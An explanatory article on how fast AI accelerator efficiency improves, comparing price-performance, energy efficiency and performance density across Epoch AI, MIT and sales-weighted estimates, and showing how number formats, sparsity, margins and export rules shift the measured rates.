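# How fast AI hardware becomes more efficient, and what that rate does in growth models

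## What hardware efficiency is and how its growth is stated

Hardware efficiency is the amount of computation a chip delivers per unit of some input, usually a dollar of purchase price, a watt of power or a square millimetre of silicon. It has been rising for two decades in the chips that train and run AI models. Published growth rates range from under 30% to over 60% a year. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the evidence, and the rest comes from dividing by different inputs, counting different kinds of arithmetic, or expressing the same growth in different mathematical forms.

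Forecasters need the rate because they usually start from how much money companies will spend or how much electricity they can get, and have to convert that into an amount of computation. Differences in the rate compound. Over ten years, computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 11 at 27% a year and about 58 at 50% a year.

### The chips and their units

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first made for drawing images) and Google's TPUs. A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, and running it consists mostly of multiplying such tables together. Each entry in the result is a sum of products and can be calculated without the other entries, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of entries at once.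 An ordinary processor has fewer, more flexible units and is better for work that must be done one step at a time.

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions, or about two billion FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 that has become the usual standard of comparison, runs at around 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed, it would finish that multiplication in two millionths of a second. *GATE* (2025) gives its yearly capacity as about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. GATE is a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs.

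A figure in FLOP/s is hard to interpret without its number format, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rough rule that halving the bits doubles a chip's speed. The H100 is rated at 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second) in FP8, the reference value in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and at about half that in 16-bit arithmetic. A comparison that rates an old chip in FP16 and a new one in FP8 therefore includes a doubling that comes from the shorter format, not from faster 16-bit arithmetic.

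US export law adjusts for the length of the numbers a chip processes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines Total Processing Performance (TPP) as a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers. A chip reaches the rule's threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. The H100 scores about 15,800 at 8 bits (1,979 × 8) and about the same at 16. TPP thus removes most of the gain from shorter numbers, so a TPP series will grow more slowly than a FLOP/s series that moves to shorter formats over time. The rule also counts only "dense" arithmetic, whereas data sheets sometimes quote a higher speed for "sparse" tables, in which the chip skips zeros.

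Analysts often add up different kinds of chip in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

FLOP/s, TPP and H100-equivalents are all based on theoretical speeds, and leave out the time a real chip spends waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory. A chip bound for China qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

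### Three ratios

Dividing a chip's speed by its price gives price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar. Dividing by the power it draws gives energy efficiency, in FLOP/s per watt, which is the same number as FLOP per joule because a watt is a joule per second. Dividing by the area of its silicon gives performance density. (The export rules use that last term too, but with TPP on top.)

The ratios need not move together. Here are two invented chips, the newer one released two years after the older and both rated in the same number format:

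| | Older chip | Newer chip | Change over two years | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1,000 teraFLOP/s | 3,000 teraFLOP/s | 3× | 1.73× |
| Price | $20,000 | $30,000 | 1.5× | 1.22× |
| Power | 500 W | 1,000 W | 2× | 1.41× |
| Silicon area | 800 mm² | 2,000 mm² | 2.5× | 1.58× |
| Price-performance | 0.05 teraFLOP/s per dollar | 0.10 | 2× | 1.41× |
| Energy efficiency | 2 teraFLOP/s per watt | 3 | 1.5× | 1.22× |
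| Performance density | 1.25 teraFLOP/s per mm² | 1.5 | 1.2× | 1.10× |

The newer chip is three times as fast, but it is also larger and dearer and draws more power. Hardware has improved by 41%, 22% or 10% a year, depending on the input. (The 73% in the top row is growth in speed per chip, which is not an efficiency at all, since a manufacturer can raise it just by making the chip bigger.)

Each ratio belongs to one identity:

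- compute bought = spending × price-performance
- compute powered = power × energy efficiency
- compute made = silicon area × performance density

"Compute" means computing power, measured here in FLOP/s. The right efficiency ratio for a model depends on the model's input. Suppose a forecaster projects the electricity available to data centres and uses it to estimate compute. For these invented chips, energy efficiency grows 22% a year and price-performance grows 41%. If the forecaster multiplies by growth in price-performance instead of energy efficiency, the forecast is too high by a factor of two after five years.

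The identities also show what happens when several inputs are limited. A company might have $300 million and 10 megawatts of power for chips, and a supplier that can make 8 square metres of usable silicon. That is enough money for 15,000 of the older chips, enough power for 20,000 and enough silicon for 10,000. For the newer chip, the limits are 10,000, 10,000 and 4,000. Silicon is the bottleneck both times, so the company's compute rises by a factor of 1.2 even though price-performance has doubled. In a real market, the shortage would probably also raise the chip's price, which would lower measured price-performance with no change in the chip itself.

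Dividing price-performance by energy efficiency gives watts per dollar, the power needed to run each dollar's worth of chips. In the invented example, it rises by a third. For real chips, it has stayed roughly flat, according to Epoch AI, because the two efficiencies have improved at about the same pace. A company that doubles its spending on chips should therefore expect to need about twice as much power to run them.

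The input and the ratio must also cover the same equipment. The chip prices in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* exclude servers, networking and buildings, and a data centre typically draws about twice the combined rated power of its chips. Multiplying a data centre's whole budget or power supply by a chip-level ratio therefore overstates the compute. This mistake doesn't change the growth rate as long as the overhead stays a constant share of the total.

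Some authors use FLOP per dollar, the total computation a chip performs over its working life divided by its price, instead of FLOP/s per dollar. Converting between the two requires assuming how long the chip runs. *GATE* uses FLOP per year per dollar, which is about 10^18 for an H100 at $30,000. If working life and usage do not change from one generation to the next, all three measures grow at the same rate.

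### Ways of stating the growth

Let G be the yearly growth factor, so that G = 1.35 means 35% more each year. Three other forms are common.

- The log growth rate, or continuously compounded rate, is g = ln G.
- The doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ g, or about 0.693 ÷ g.
- Orders of magnitude per year, the number of tenfold increases in a year, is log₁₀ G, or about 0.434 × g.

| Yearly growth factor | Log growth rate | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
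|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27× | 0.239 | 2.90 years | 0.104 |
| 1.35× | 0.300 | 2.31 years | 0.130 |
| 1.5× | 0.405 | 1.71 years | 0.176 |
| 2× | 0.693 | 1.00 year | 0.301 |

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 1.41× a year. Computation does not necessarily grow at the same rate as transistor count.

The log growth rate causes the most confusion because it is also written as a percentage. A doubling every 2.5 years is annual growth of 32% (2^(1/2.5) = 1.32), or a log growth rate of 27.7% (0.693 ÷ 2.5 = 0.277). *GATE* sets its starting rate at 27.5% a year and uses it as a log growth rate in a continuous-time equation, so the equivalent annual growth is 31.7%. Entering 0.32 in such an equation by mistake would produce annual growth of 38%. Over ten years, a constant 2.5-year doubling time gives growth by a factor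 of 16. Treating 27.7% as annual growth gives a factor of 11.5, and entering 32% as a log growth rate gives 24.5.

The conversions can also be used to check whether published numbers are consistent. Epoch AI states in one sentence that the energy efficiency of leading chips grows roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. But growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years requires growth of only 29% a year. Epoch AI's example is an Nvidia B200 from 2024, which does about three times as much computation per watt as an A100 from 2020. That is growth of 32% a year, which is closer to 29% than to 40%.

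Converting a doubling time to a yearly growth rate swaps the ends of its error range, because a shorter doubling time means faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, found a doubling time of 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.24 to 2.72. That is yearly growth of 33%, with an interval from 29% to 36%.

Comparing two chips can give a very different growth rate from the trend across many. According to an Epoch AI overview, Nvidia's H100 cost about six times as much as its P100 of 2016 and does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. That is growth of 60% a year over six years, while the overview's trend across chip generations is a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% a year. Number formats probably account for part of the gap, since the H100 has fast 8-bit arithmetic and the P100 does not.

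### More chips and better software

A company's compute can grow because its chips are more efficient or because it has more of them, and the two effects multiply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI's near future, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25× a year, from a factor of 1.35 for chip efficiency and 1.65 for chip production. It measures efficiency by performance density, which is performance per unit of silicon area, and production by silicon area. The two log growth rates, 0.30 and 0.50, add up to the total, so efficiency supplies a little under two fifths of the growth. Quoting 2.25× as the rate of hardware improvement would overstate the improvement several times over, as 125% a year instead of 35%.

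Counting chips does not fully separate growth in quantity from growth in efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% in number and doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The average chip shipped was therefore about 21% faster. Whether it was also more efficient depends on how its price, power use and area changed.

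Better algorithms are another, separate source of progress. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish hardware price-performance, which determines how many operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, which determines how well a model performs for a given number of operations. Their example is an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold drop. They estimate that price-performance doubles about every two years, which gives a factor of 4 over that period. They also cite work in which the computation needed for the task halved every nine months, which gives a factor of about 40. Multiplied together, the two factors give a 160-fold drop, close to the observed one, with hardware contributing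 much less than algorithms.

Modellers often combine hardware and software efficiency into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. This combined measure obscures a difference in timing that *GATE* includes in its equations. Better software improves installed chips as well as new ones, while better hardware improves only chips bought afterwards. Suppose a company owns 100 units of compute and is about to buy 50 more. If price-performance doubles before the purchase, the same money buys 100 units and the company ends up with 200. If software efficiency doubles instead, its 150 units do the work of 300.

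Gains from shorter number formats depend on both hardware and software. Chip designers have to build fast 8-bit arithmetic into the chip, and AI developers have to find ways to train and run models at that precision. Most published rates include the whole gain as hardware progress when FLOP/s is measured in the shorter format, and exclude it when the format is held fixed.

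## Rates estimated from chip specification sheets

Most published rates of hardware improvement come from manufacturers' chip data sheets. An analyst tabulates each chip's peak speed, launch price and rated power, then fits a trend line against release date. The data are free and go back to about 2006, but the method leaves the analyst many choices that affect the result. For example, one group estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36% a year, while another estimates 62%.

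### From data sheets to a growth rate

Manufacturers calculate peak speed rather than measure it. An Nvidia H100 has 16,896 cores for 32-bit arithmetic. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.98 billion cycles a second, so the peak is 16,896 × 2 × 1.98 billion, or about 67 teraFLOP/s. The chip also has tensor cores, separate units that multiply small tables of numbers in one go, with a peak of about 990 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. For power, analysts use thermal design power (TDP), the amount of heat the cooling system must be able to remove.

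Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out the usual procedure for turning such figures into a rate. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they fit

ln Y = a + βt

where Y is the speed (or the speed per dollar or per watt) and t is the release year. Least squares picks the values of a and β that make the squared vertical gaps between the chips and the line as small as possible in total. The slope β is a log growth rate, which they convert to yearly growth and a doubling time.

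The delta method, an approximation, converts the standard error σ of the slope β into an error of e^β × σ in yearly growth and (ln 2 ÷ β²) × σ in the doubling time. For example, a slope of 0.484 with a standard error of 0.015 means growth of 62% a year, give or take 2.4 percentage points, and a doubling time of 1.43 years, give or take 0.04.

If the regressions for speed, price and speed per dollar all use the same chips, the slope for speed per dollar is exactly the slope for speed minus the slope for price, because the logarithm of speed per dollar is the logarithm of speed minus the logarithm of price. For example, if speed grows 62% a year and price grows 15%, speed per dollar grows 41% (1.62 ÷ 1.15).

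Some authors fit price per unit of speed instead, and the yearly fall in price is easy to misread as the yearly rise in speed per dollar. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* found that the lowest available price for 32-bit speed fell about 17% a year, or tenfold in about 12.5 years. A 17% fall in price is a 20% rise in speed per dollar (1 ÷ 0.83), which doubles it in about 3.7 years. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of earlier work listed the AI Impacts trend with a doubling time of 4.4 years, which is what 17% growth in speed per dollar would give.

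### Epoch AI's estimates

That 2022 study, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, is the source of the 33% a year for 470 GPUs. Epoch AI merged two existing lists of 223 and 413 GPUs, removed duplicates, and dropped everything from before 2006 because early graphics chips did not run general-purpose programs and their speeds were hard to check. It used 32-bit speed for the main estimate and then tried several subsets:

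| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of speed per dollar | Yearly growth (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 32-bit | 470 | 2.46 years | 33% (29–36%) |
| All with a 16-bit figure, 16-bit | 91 | 2.30 years | 35% (21–51%) |
| Those used in machine-learning papers | 26 | 2.07 years | 40% (25–57%) |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 26% (22–31%) |

The 40% rate for machine-learning GPUs comes from only 26 chips, and the overall rate falls well within its uncertainty interval. Epoch AI also suspected that some of the 40% was not hardware progress. If laboratories move from mid-range to top-range chips as their budgets grow, the trend across the chips they use will rise faster than the chips themselves improve. Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

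Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) used data on 47 accelerators from notable machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023, and on 1,948 GPUs of all kinds. For the machine-learning accelerators, 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years (35% a year), speed per dollar every 2.1 years (39%) and speed per watt every 3.0 years (26%). Epoch AI refitted each trend to 1,000 random resamples of the chips, and the middle 90% of the yearly rates ran from 31% to 39% for speed, 27% to 54% for speed per dollar and 23% to 29% for speed per watt. For GPUs of all kinds, the doubling times were 2.3 years for speed, 2.5 for speed per dollar and 2.7 for speed per watt.

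The range for performance per dollar is so wide partly because only 33 of the chips had usable prices, and some of those were estimates. Google rents out its TPUs instead of selling them, so Epoch AI estimated their prices from the cloud rental price, assuming a 40% profit margin and a two-year working life.

All of these trends are for 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores. Epoch AI found that chips with tensor cores ran 16-bit arithmetic, on average, about eight times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. That gain equals three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the trend rate, and Epoch AI treated it as additional to the trend.

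Epoch AI's later estimates also treat tensor cores and new number formats as additional improvements. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* draws on a database of over 170 accelerators, and its doubling time corresponds to 36% annual growth in 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's later figures are about 30% a year for speed per dollar and about 40% a year for speed per watt, although the doubling time it gives for speed per watt implies 29%.

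### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected specifications for a narrower set of chips, 102 GPUs that Nvidia sold for data centres between 2007 and 2025. They ran each regression on the whole set, then on only the fastest GPU from each year, judged by the average of its peak 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit speeds.

The intervals below are approximate, calculated from each series' sample size and R² (the share of the variation in the logarithms that the fitted line explains), assuming each chip is an independent observation.

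| Series | Chips | Yearly growth | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 102 | 62.3% | 58–66% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 68 | 40.8% | 38–44% |
| 32-bit speed | 102 | 51.4% | 48–55% |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 68 | 31.3% | 28–34% |
| 16-bit speed, fastest each year | 18 | 68.7% | 63–74% |
| 16-bit speed per watt, fastest each year | 18 | 55.4% | 49–62% |
| Launch price | 68 | 14.8% | 12–18% |

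Chips are not really independent observations, though. The dataset includes the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market from designs almost identical to the A100 and H100. The full H100 design has 18,432 32-bit cores, but Nvidia sells versions with 16,896 or 14,592 switched on, partly so that it can sell chips with a few manufacturing defects. One engineering advance can therefore appear as several points on the chart, which makes the intervals too narrow.

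Rated power rose 4.6% a year across the full set, much more slowly than price. Computation per watt has therefore improved faster than computation per dollar, at about 55% a year compared with 41% in 16-bit arithmetic. This fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that the two have improved at roughly the same rate, so a forecaster who converts dollars into megawatts will get different answers from the two sources.

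64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI mostly does not, has improved far less. Its speed doubled every 2.05 years on GPUs with many 64-bit cores and every 3.79 years on those with few. Del Sozzo and colleagues put Nvidia's B300, from 2025, in the second group because it has so few 64-bit cores, even though it is one of the company's most powerful chips.

### The tensor-core jump

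Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their 16-bit rate is so far above Epoch AI's. Epoch AI mixes many kinds of device, and it fits ordinary cores and tensor cores separately, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them into one series. Before 2016, Nvidia's chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic and did 16-bit work at their 32-bit speed, so they use that speed for the earlier years. They use the native 16-bit speed from 2016 and the tensor-core speed from 2017. Together, the two changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

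An invented series shows how much this can matter. Suppose one chip comes out each year from 2007 to 2025, and speed grows 36% a year apart from an extra tenfold jump between 2016 and 2017. Growth from the first chip to the last averages 55% a year, but the fitted line rises 63% a year. Least squares gives most weight to the chips at the two ends, and a jump in the middle raises the whole second half of the data relative to the first, so the slope overstates the jump's contribution to average growth by about 40%.

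The fastest real GPUs of each year show the same pattern, with 16-bit speed rising from 0.35 teraFLOP/s in 2007 to 2,250 in 2025. Growth between those two endpoints averages 63% a year, compared with 68.7% for the fitted trend.

Joining the series could therefore account for almost the entire gap between 36% and 62%, but it probably can't do the same for 32-bit arithmetic. Tensor cores gained a 32-bit mode only in 2020, and Epoch AI found that this mode was on average about five times as fast as the ordinary cores. Adding a fivefold jump in 2020 to Epoch AI's later 32-bit trend of 28% a year raises the fitted slope to about 43%, still short of 51%, so the choice of chips must explain some of the rest.

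The better treatment depends on what the rate is for. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that ordinary cores and tensor cores share space on the chip, so a designer who adds more of one has to give up some of the other. That is a good reason to count them together in a history of what AI developers could buy, but a weaker reason to project the 62% rate into the future, because doing so assumes there will be another improvement as large as the tensor core.

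The most recent chips show little sign of it in 16-bit arithmetic. Peak speed rose 31% a year, from about 990 teraFLOP/s for the H100 in 2022 to 2,250 for the B300 in 2025, and the B300 needed two pieces of silicon to reach that speed. Rated power rose from 700 to 1,100 watts, so speed per watt grew only 13% a year. Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, but these rates are far below 62% and 55%. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that their rates will continue.

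### Number formats and sparsity

Between the H100 and the B300, Nvidia put much of its effort into 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support. The B300 reaches about 14,000 teraFLOP/s in 4-bit numbers, seven times the H100's 8-bit speed. Comparing each chip at the shortest number format it supports therefore gives growth of 92% a year instead of 31%.

Huang's law, the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that its GPUs improve much faster than Moore's Law predicts, has rested on comparisons of this kind. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a recent version implies improvement of 138% a year, and they object to it on two grounds. First, an operation on 4-bit numbers is less useful than one on 16-bit numbers, so the two should not count equally. Second, the gains from shortening numbers are limited. A designer can halve the length of a 16-bit number only four times before reaching a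 single bit, so if each halving doubles the speed, shorter numbers can contribute at most a factor of 16.

The case for holding the number format fixed is strongest for forecasts, because a gain that cannot be repeated distorts them most. When measuring what users have gained, a fixed format can understate the improvement, since a developer who has moved a model from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gets more work out of each chip. The choice of format can also change how chips rank. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, an AMD gaming card offered the most 32-bit speed per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar when it used 4-bit integers.

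Even the fixed-format series include some changes in number format. The 16-bit series starts with chips that could only work in 32 bits, so it includes one halving of number length. The 32-bit series switches in 2020 to TF32, a 19-bit Nvidia format that Del Sozzo and colleagues treat as 32-bit. Part of the 51% a year therefore comes from shorter numbers.

Sparsity has a similar effect. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which doubles the peak speed. Counting this raises estimated growth in 16-bit speed from 62% to 73% a year, and growth per dollar from 41% to 50%. Most of the main estimates rightly leave it out, since a developer gets the extra speed only by forcing a model's numbers into that pattern. Including it also makes recent progress look faster than it was for ordinary models, because the feature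 arrived late in the period.

### Which chips and which dollars

The estimates are much closer together per dollar than they are for speed alone:

| Study | Chips | Format | Prices | Growth in speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 32-bit | Listed price | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips | 32-bit | Launch or rental price, adjusted for inflation | 39% |
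| Epoch AI, later | Leading datacenter GPUs | 16-bit and 32-bit | Share of server price, adjusted for inflation | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 32-bit | Launch price, unadjusted | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 16-bit | Launch price, unadjusted | 41% |

Differences in price growth explain the convergence. In the 2022 study, speed and speed per dollar grew at nearly the same rate, so the price of a typical GPU rose only about 2% a year. Nvidia's datacenter GPUs became 15% more expensive each year. Restricting the sample to them gives faster growth in speed, but higher prices offset much of the gain in speed per dollar.

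Choosing only the best chips works the same way. For the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, 16-bit speed grew 68.7% a year, against 62.3% for the full set. But launch prices for those fastest GPUs rose 22.7% a year, so their speed per dollar grew only about 37%. The choice doesn't affect the growth rate of speed per watt. Epoch AI's 2022 subset instead selected chips for best value, which lowered the estimated rate from 33% to 26%.

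Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Epoch AI for giving rarely used devices as much weight as standard ones. The criticism is fair, but their own work has a milder form of the same problem, since it counts an obscure Nvidia card as much as the H100. The obvious remedy is to weight chips by sales, and Epoch AI gets a rate of about 49% a year that way for 2023 to 2025. Looking only at Nvidia also misses its competitors' progress, and AMD's best chips have recently overtaken Nvidia's in peak 16-bit speed.

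They make a related criticism of work by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who used a database of GPUs of every class, without tensor cores, and found that the price of computation fell 24% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues present this as very different from their own results. For speed per dollar, it isn't. A 24% fall in price is a 32% rise in speed per dollar, almost the same as their 31.3% for 32-bit arithmetic. (The match may be partly luck. Baily and colleagues also report that speed rose 23% a year and prices fell 1%, which together give a rise of only 24%.)

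A later start date can raise or lower the estimated rate. In the invented series with one tenfold jump, a line fitted from 2007 rises 63% a year. Starting in 2012 raises that to 71%, because the same jump falls within a shorter period, and starting in 2017, just after the jump, lowers it to 36%. Any estimate that includes 2016 and 2017 depends heavily on how many years it covers before and after them.

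Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices that are not adjusted for inflation. Inflation makes newer chips look more expensive than they are relative to other goods, so correcting for it raises the estimated rate. With general inflation of 2.5% a year, for example, their estimate would rise from 40.8% to 44%.

Epoch AI makes that correction in its later estimate, using a producer price index for the data industry. It also replaces the price of the chip with one eighth of the price of an Nvidia DGX server, which holds eight GPUs and the equipment that connects them. This raises the estimated rate if the chip's price grows by a larger percentage than the other equipment's, and lowers it if the reverse is true. Suppose a new chip is six times as fast as an old one and costs $30,000 instead of $10,000, while its share of the other equipment costs $10,000 instead of $8,000. Speed per dollar is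 then twice as high using the chip's price, but 2.7 times as high using the server's.

### What peak figures leave out

Manufacturers calculate a chip's peak speed from its boost clock, the fastest rate at which it can run. A chip cannot hold that rate for long, because it soon exceeds its power limit, heats up and has to slow down. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that TDP is about two thirds of the most power a chip can draw, and the average power drawn during real work differs from both.

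Real programs also leave much of a chip idle. Epoch AI cites estimates that training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of peak speed, and common supercomputing tasks between 5% and 20%. The estimated growth rate is still accurate if this share stays the same from one generation of chips to the next. If the share fell from 50% to 35% over ten years, growth of 41% a year calculated from specification sheets would be 36% a year for real programs. Such a decline is plausible because the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs takes over three years to double, much longer than their arithmetic speed does.

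The prices may be the weakest part of the data. Nvidia usually announces no official price for its top datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis. They describe such a chip's launch price as more a theoretical idea than a published number. If big buyers' discounts have shrunk as AI companies compete for supply, the computation those buyers get per dollar has grown more slowly than these estimates imply. Deeper discounts would mean it has grown faster.

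## Rates estimated from chips bought and installed

Launch-price trends give every chip model equal weight, but buyers concentrate their money on a few. They keep buying a popular chip for years after its launch, often at a lower price, and the largest buyers also order chips of their own design at prices much closer to manufacturing cost. Records of sales and of finished computing clusters reflect some of these buying patterns. In these records, performance per dollar grew 49% a year for chips sold between 2023 and 2025, and 36% a year for the largest AI supercomputers since 2019.

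### Discounts, margins and in-house chips

The price of even a well-known chip like the H100 is uncertain. In the notes to its sales data, Epoch AI cites analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 in early 2024 and a report of $20,000 to $23,000 that September. Nvidia's chief executive has given totals of $100 billion for 4 million chips of the H100's generation, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI uses an average that falls from about $30,000 in 2023 to about $26,000 in 2025, a decline that a trend based on launch prices doesn't capture.

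The seller's profit also affects what buyers get. Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after the cost of production, so

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI puts the margin at about 75% for Nvidia's GPUs and 60% for Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $4,000 at Nvidia's margin and $2,500 at Broadcom's.

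The seller's margin affects the growth rate only when it changes, but the effect can be large. If engineers raise performance per dollar of production cost by 50% a year while the margin rises from 65% to 75% over three years, performance per dollar of selling price grows only 34% a year. If the margin later fell from 75% to 50%, buyers would get a one-time doubling of computation per dollar from the same chip.

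Margins also distort comparisons between Nvidia's chips and in-house ones. Google pays Broadcom roughly $4,100 for a TPU v6e. The GB200, an Nvidia B200 sold as part of a larger server system, costs about $37,000 per GPU. At those prices, the TPU offers 3.3 times as much performance per dollar. At estimated production costs of $1,750 for the TPU and $6,400 for a B200, it offers only about 1.3 times as much. This comparison is rough because the B200's production cost excludes other parts of the GB200 system. Most of the TPU's apparent advantage therefore comes from its lower margin. Google also pays for its own design work, which the chip's price excludes.

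### Epoch AI's sales-weighted estimate

Epoch AI combined its sales estimates with prices for 24 chips. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

where each sum runs over all the chips and TPP is peak speed multiplied by bit length. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The result equals the average of the chips' individual performance per dollar, weighted by how much buyers spent on each.

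A trend line through the twelve quarters rises 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%. Here is the calculation for the first and last quarters, with performance per dollar measured relative to an H100 at its 2025 price:

| Quarter | Chip | Relative performance per dollar | Spending ($ billion) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | A100 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
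| | H100 and H200 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| | Other | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| | **All** | **0.92** | **3.78** | **3.47** |
| Q4 2025 | H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.30 |
| | GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.63 |
| | Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.87 |
| | Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| | Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.78 |
| | **All** | **2.32** | **60.12** | **139.77** |

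The average in the "All" rows is total product divided by total spending. It rises by a factor of 2.54 over eleven quarters, or 40% a year, well below the fitted 49%.

The gap comes from the shape of the full series, which runs 0.92, 0.87, 0.87, 0.89, 0.94, 0.98, 1.03, 1.29, 1.60, 1.96, 2.27 and 2.32. The first quarter is unusually high because nearly a third of spending went to the "Other" group, which includes most TPUs, before H100 sales took off. Growth almost stopped in the last quarter. Both lower the rate calculated from the endpoints. The fitted line uses all twelve quarters, and its slope comes largely from the steep rise in the middle of the series. Dropping one quarter from each end raises the endpoint rate from 40% to 53%.

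A single growth rate fits these years poorly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

### One product transition

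A fairer comparison uses the same stage of two product cycles. The H100 and H200 first made up more than half of spending in the second quarter of 2023, and Blackwell first did in the second quarter of 2025. Average performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.27 between those quarters, or about 50% a year, which supports the fitted rate as a description of this cycle.

A rate estimated from chips bought and installed in one period is weaker evidence for the next period, because product transitions differ greatly in size. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 in early 2023, while the GB200 offered 91% more than the H100 in late 2024. A sample that covered the earlier transition would have given a much lower rate. From the A100, which first shipped in 2020, to the GB300 in 2025, performance per dollar rose roughly 30% a year, much closer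 to the trends from specification sheets.

Shorter number formats also raise the estimate. TPP usually removes this gain, but not for the B300, which scores about 56,000 at 4 bits (14,000 × 4) and 36,000 at 16 bits (2,250 × 16). Epoch AI's figures for the GB300, which is a B300 in a larger system, are consistent with the 4-bit score. Using the 16-bit score would lower the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40%, and the endpoint rate from 40% to about 30%. The higher rate applies to buyers whose models run in 4-bit arithmetic, while most of the gain disappears for buyers who need longer numbers.

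Changes in what people buy can also move the average without any new chip. If buyers had shifted a tenth of their spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e at the end of 2025, the average would have been 15% higher. Export policy had a similar effect. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, offered only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and took 11% of spending in early 2025. Without the H20, that quarter's average would have been 9% higher. The US government stopped its export in April 2025, so part of the later rise came from losing a poor-value product.

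The 36% to 66% interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI calculated it by resampling the data with a single price for each chip (or one per year for the H100), but its price range for the GB300 is $38,000 to $49,000. If Blackwell prices were 10% below the values it used, the endpoint rate would be about 45% instead of 40%. Neighbouring quarters also contain mostly the same chips, so twelve quarters provide much less information than twelve independent observations.

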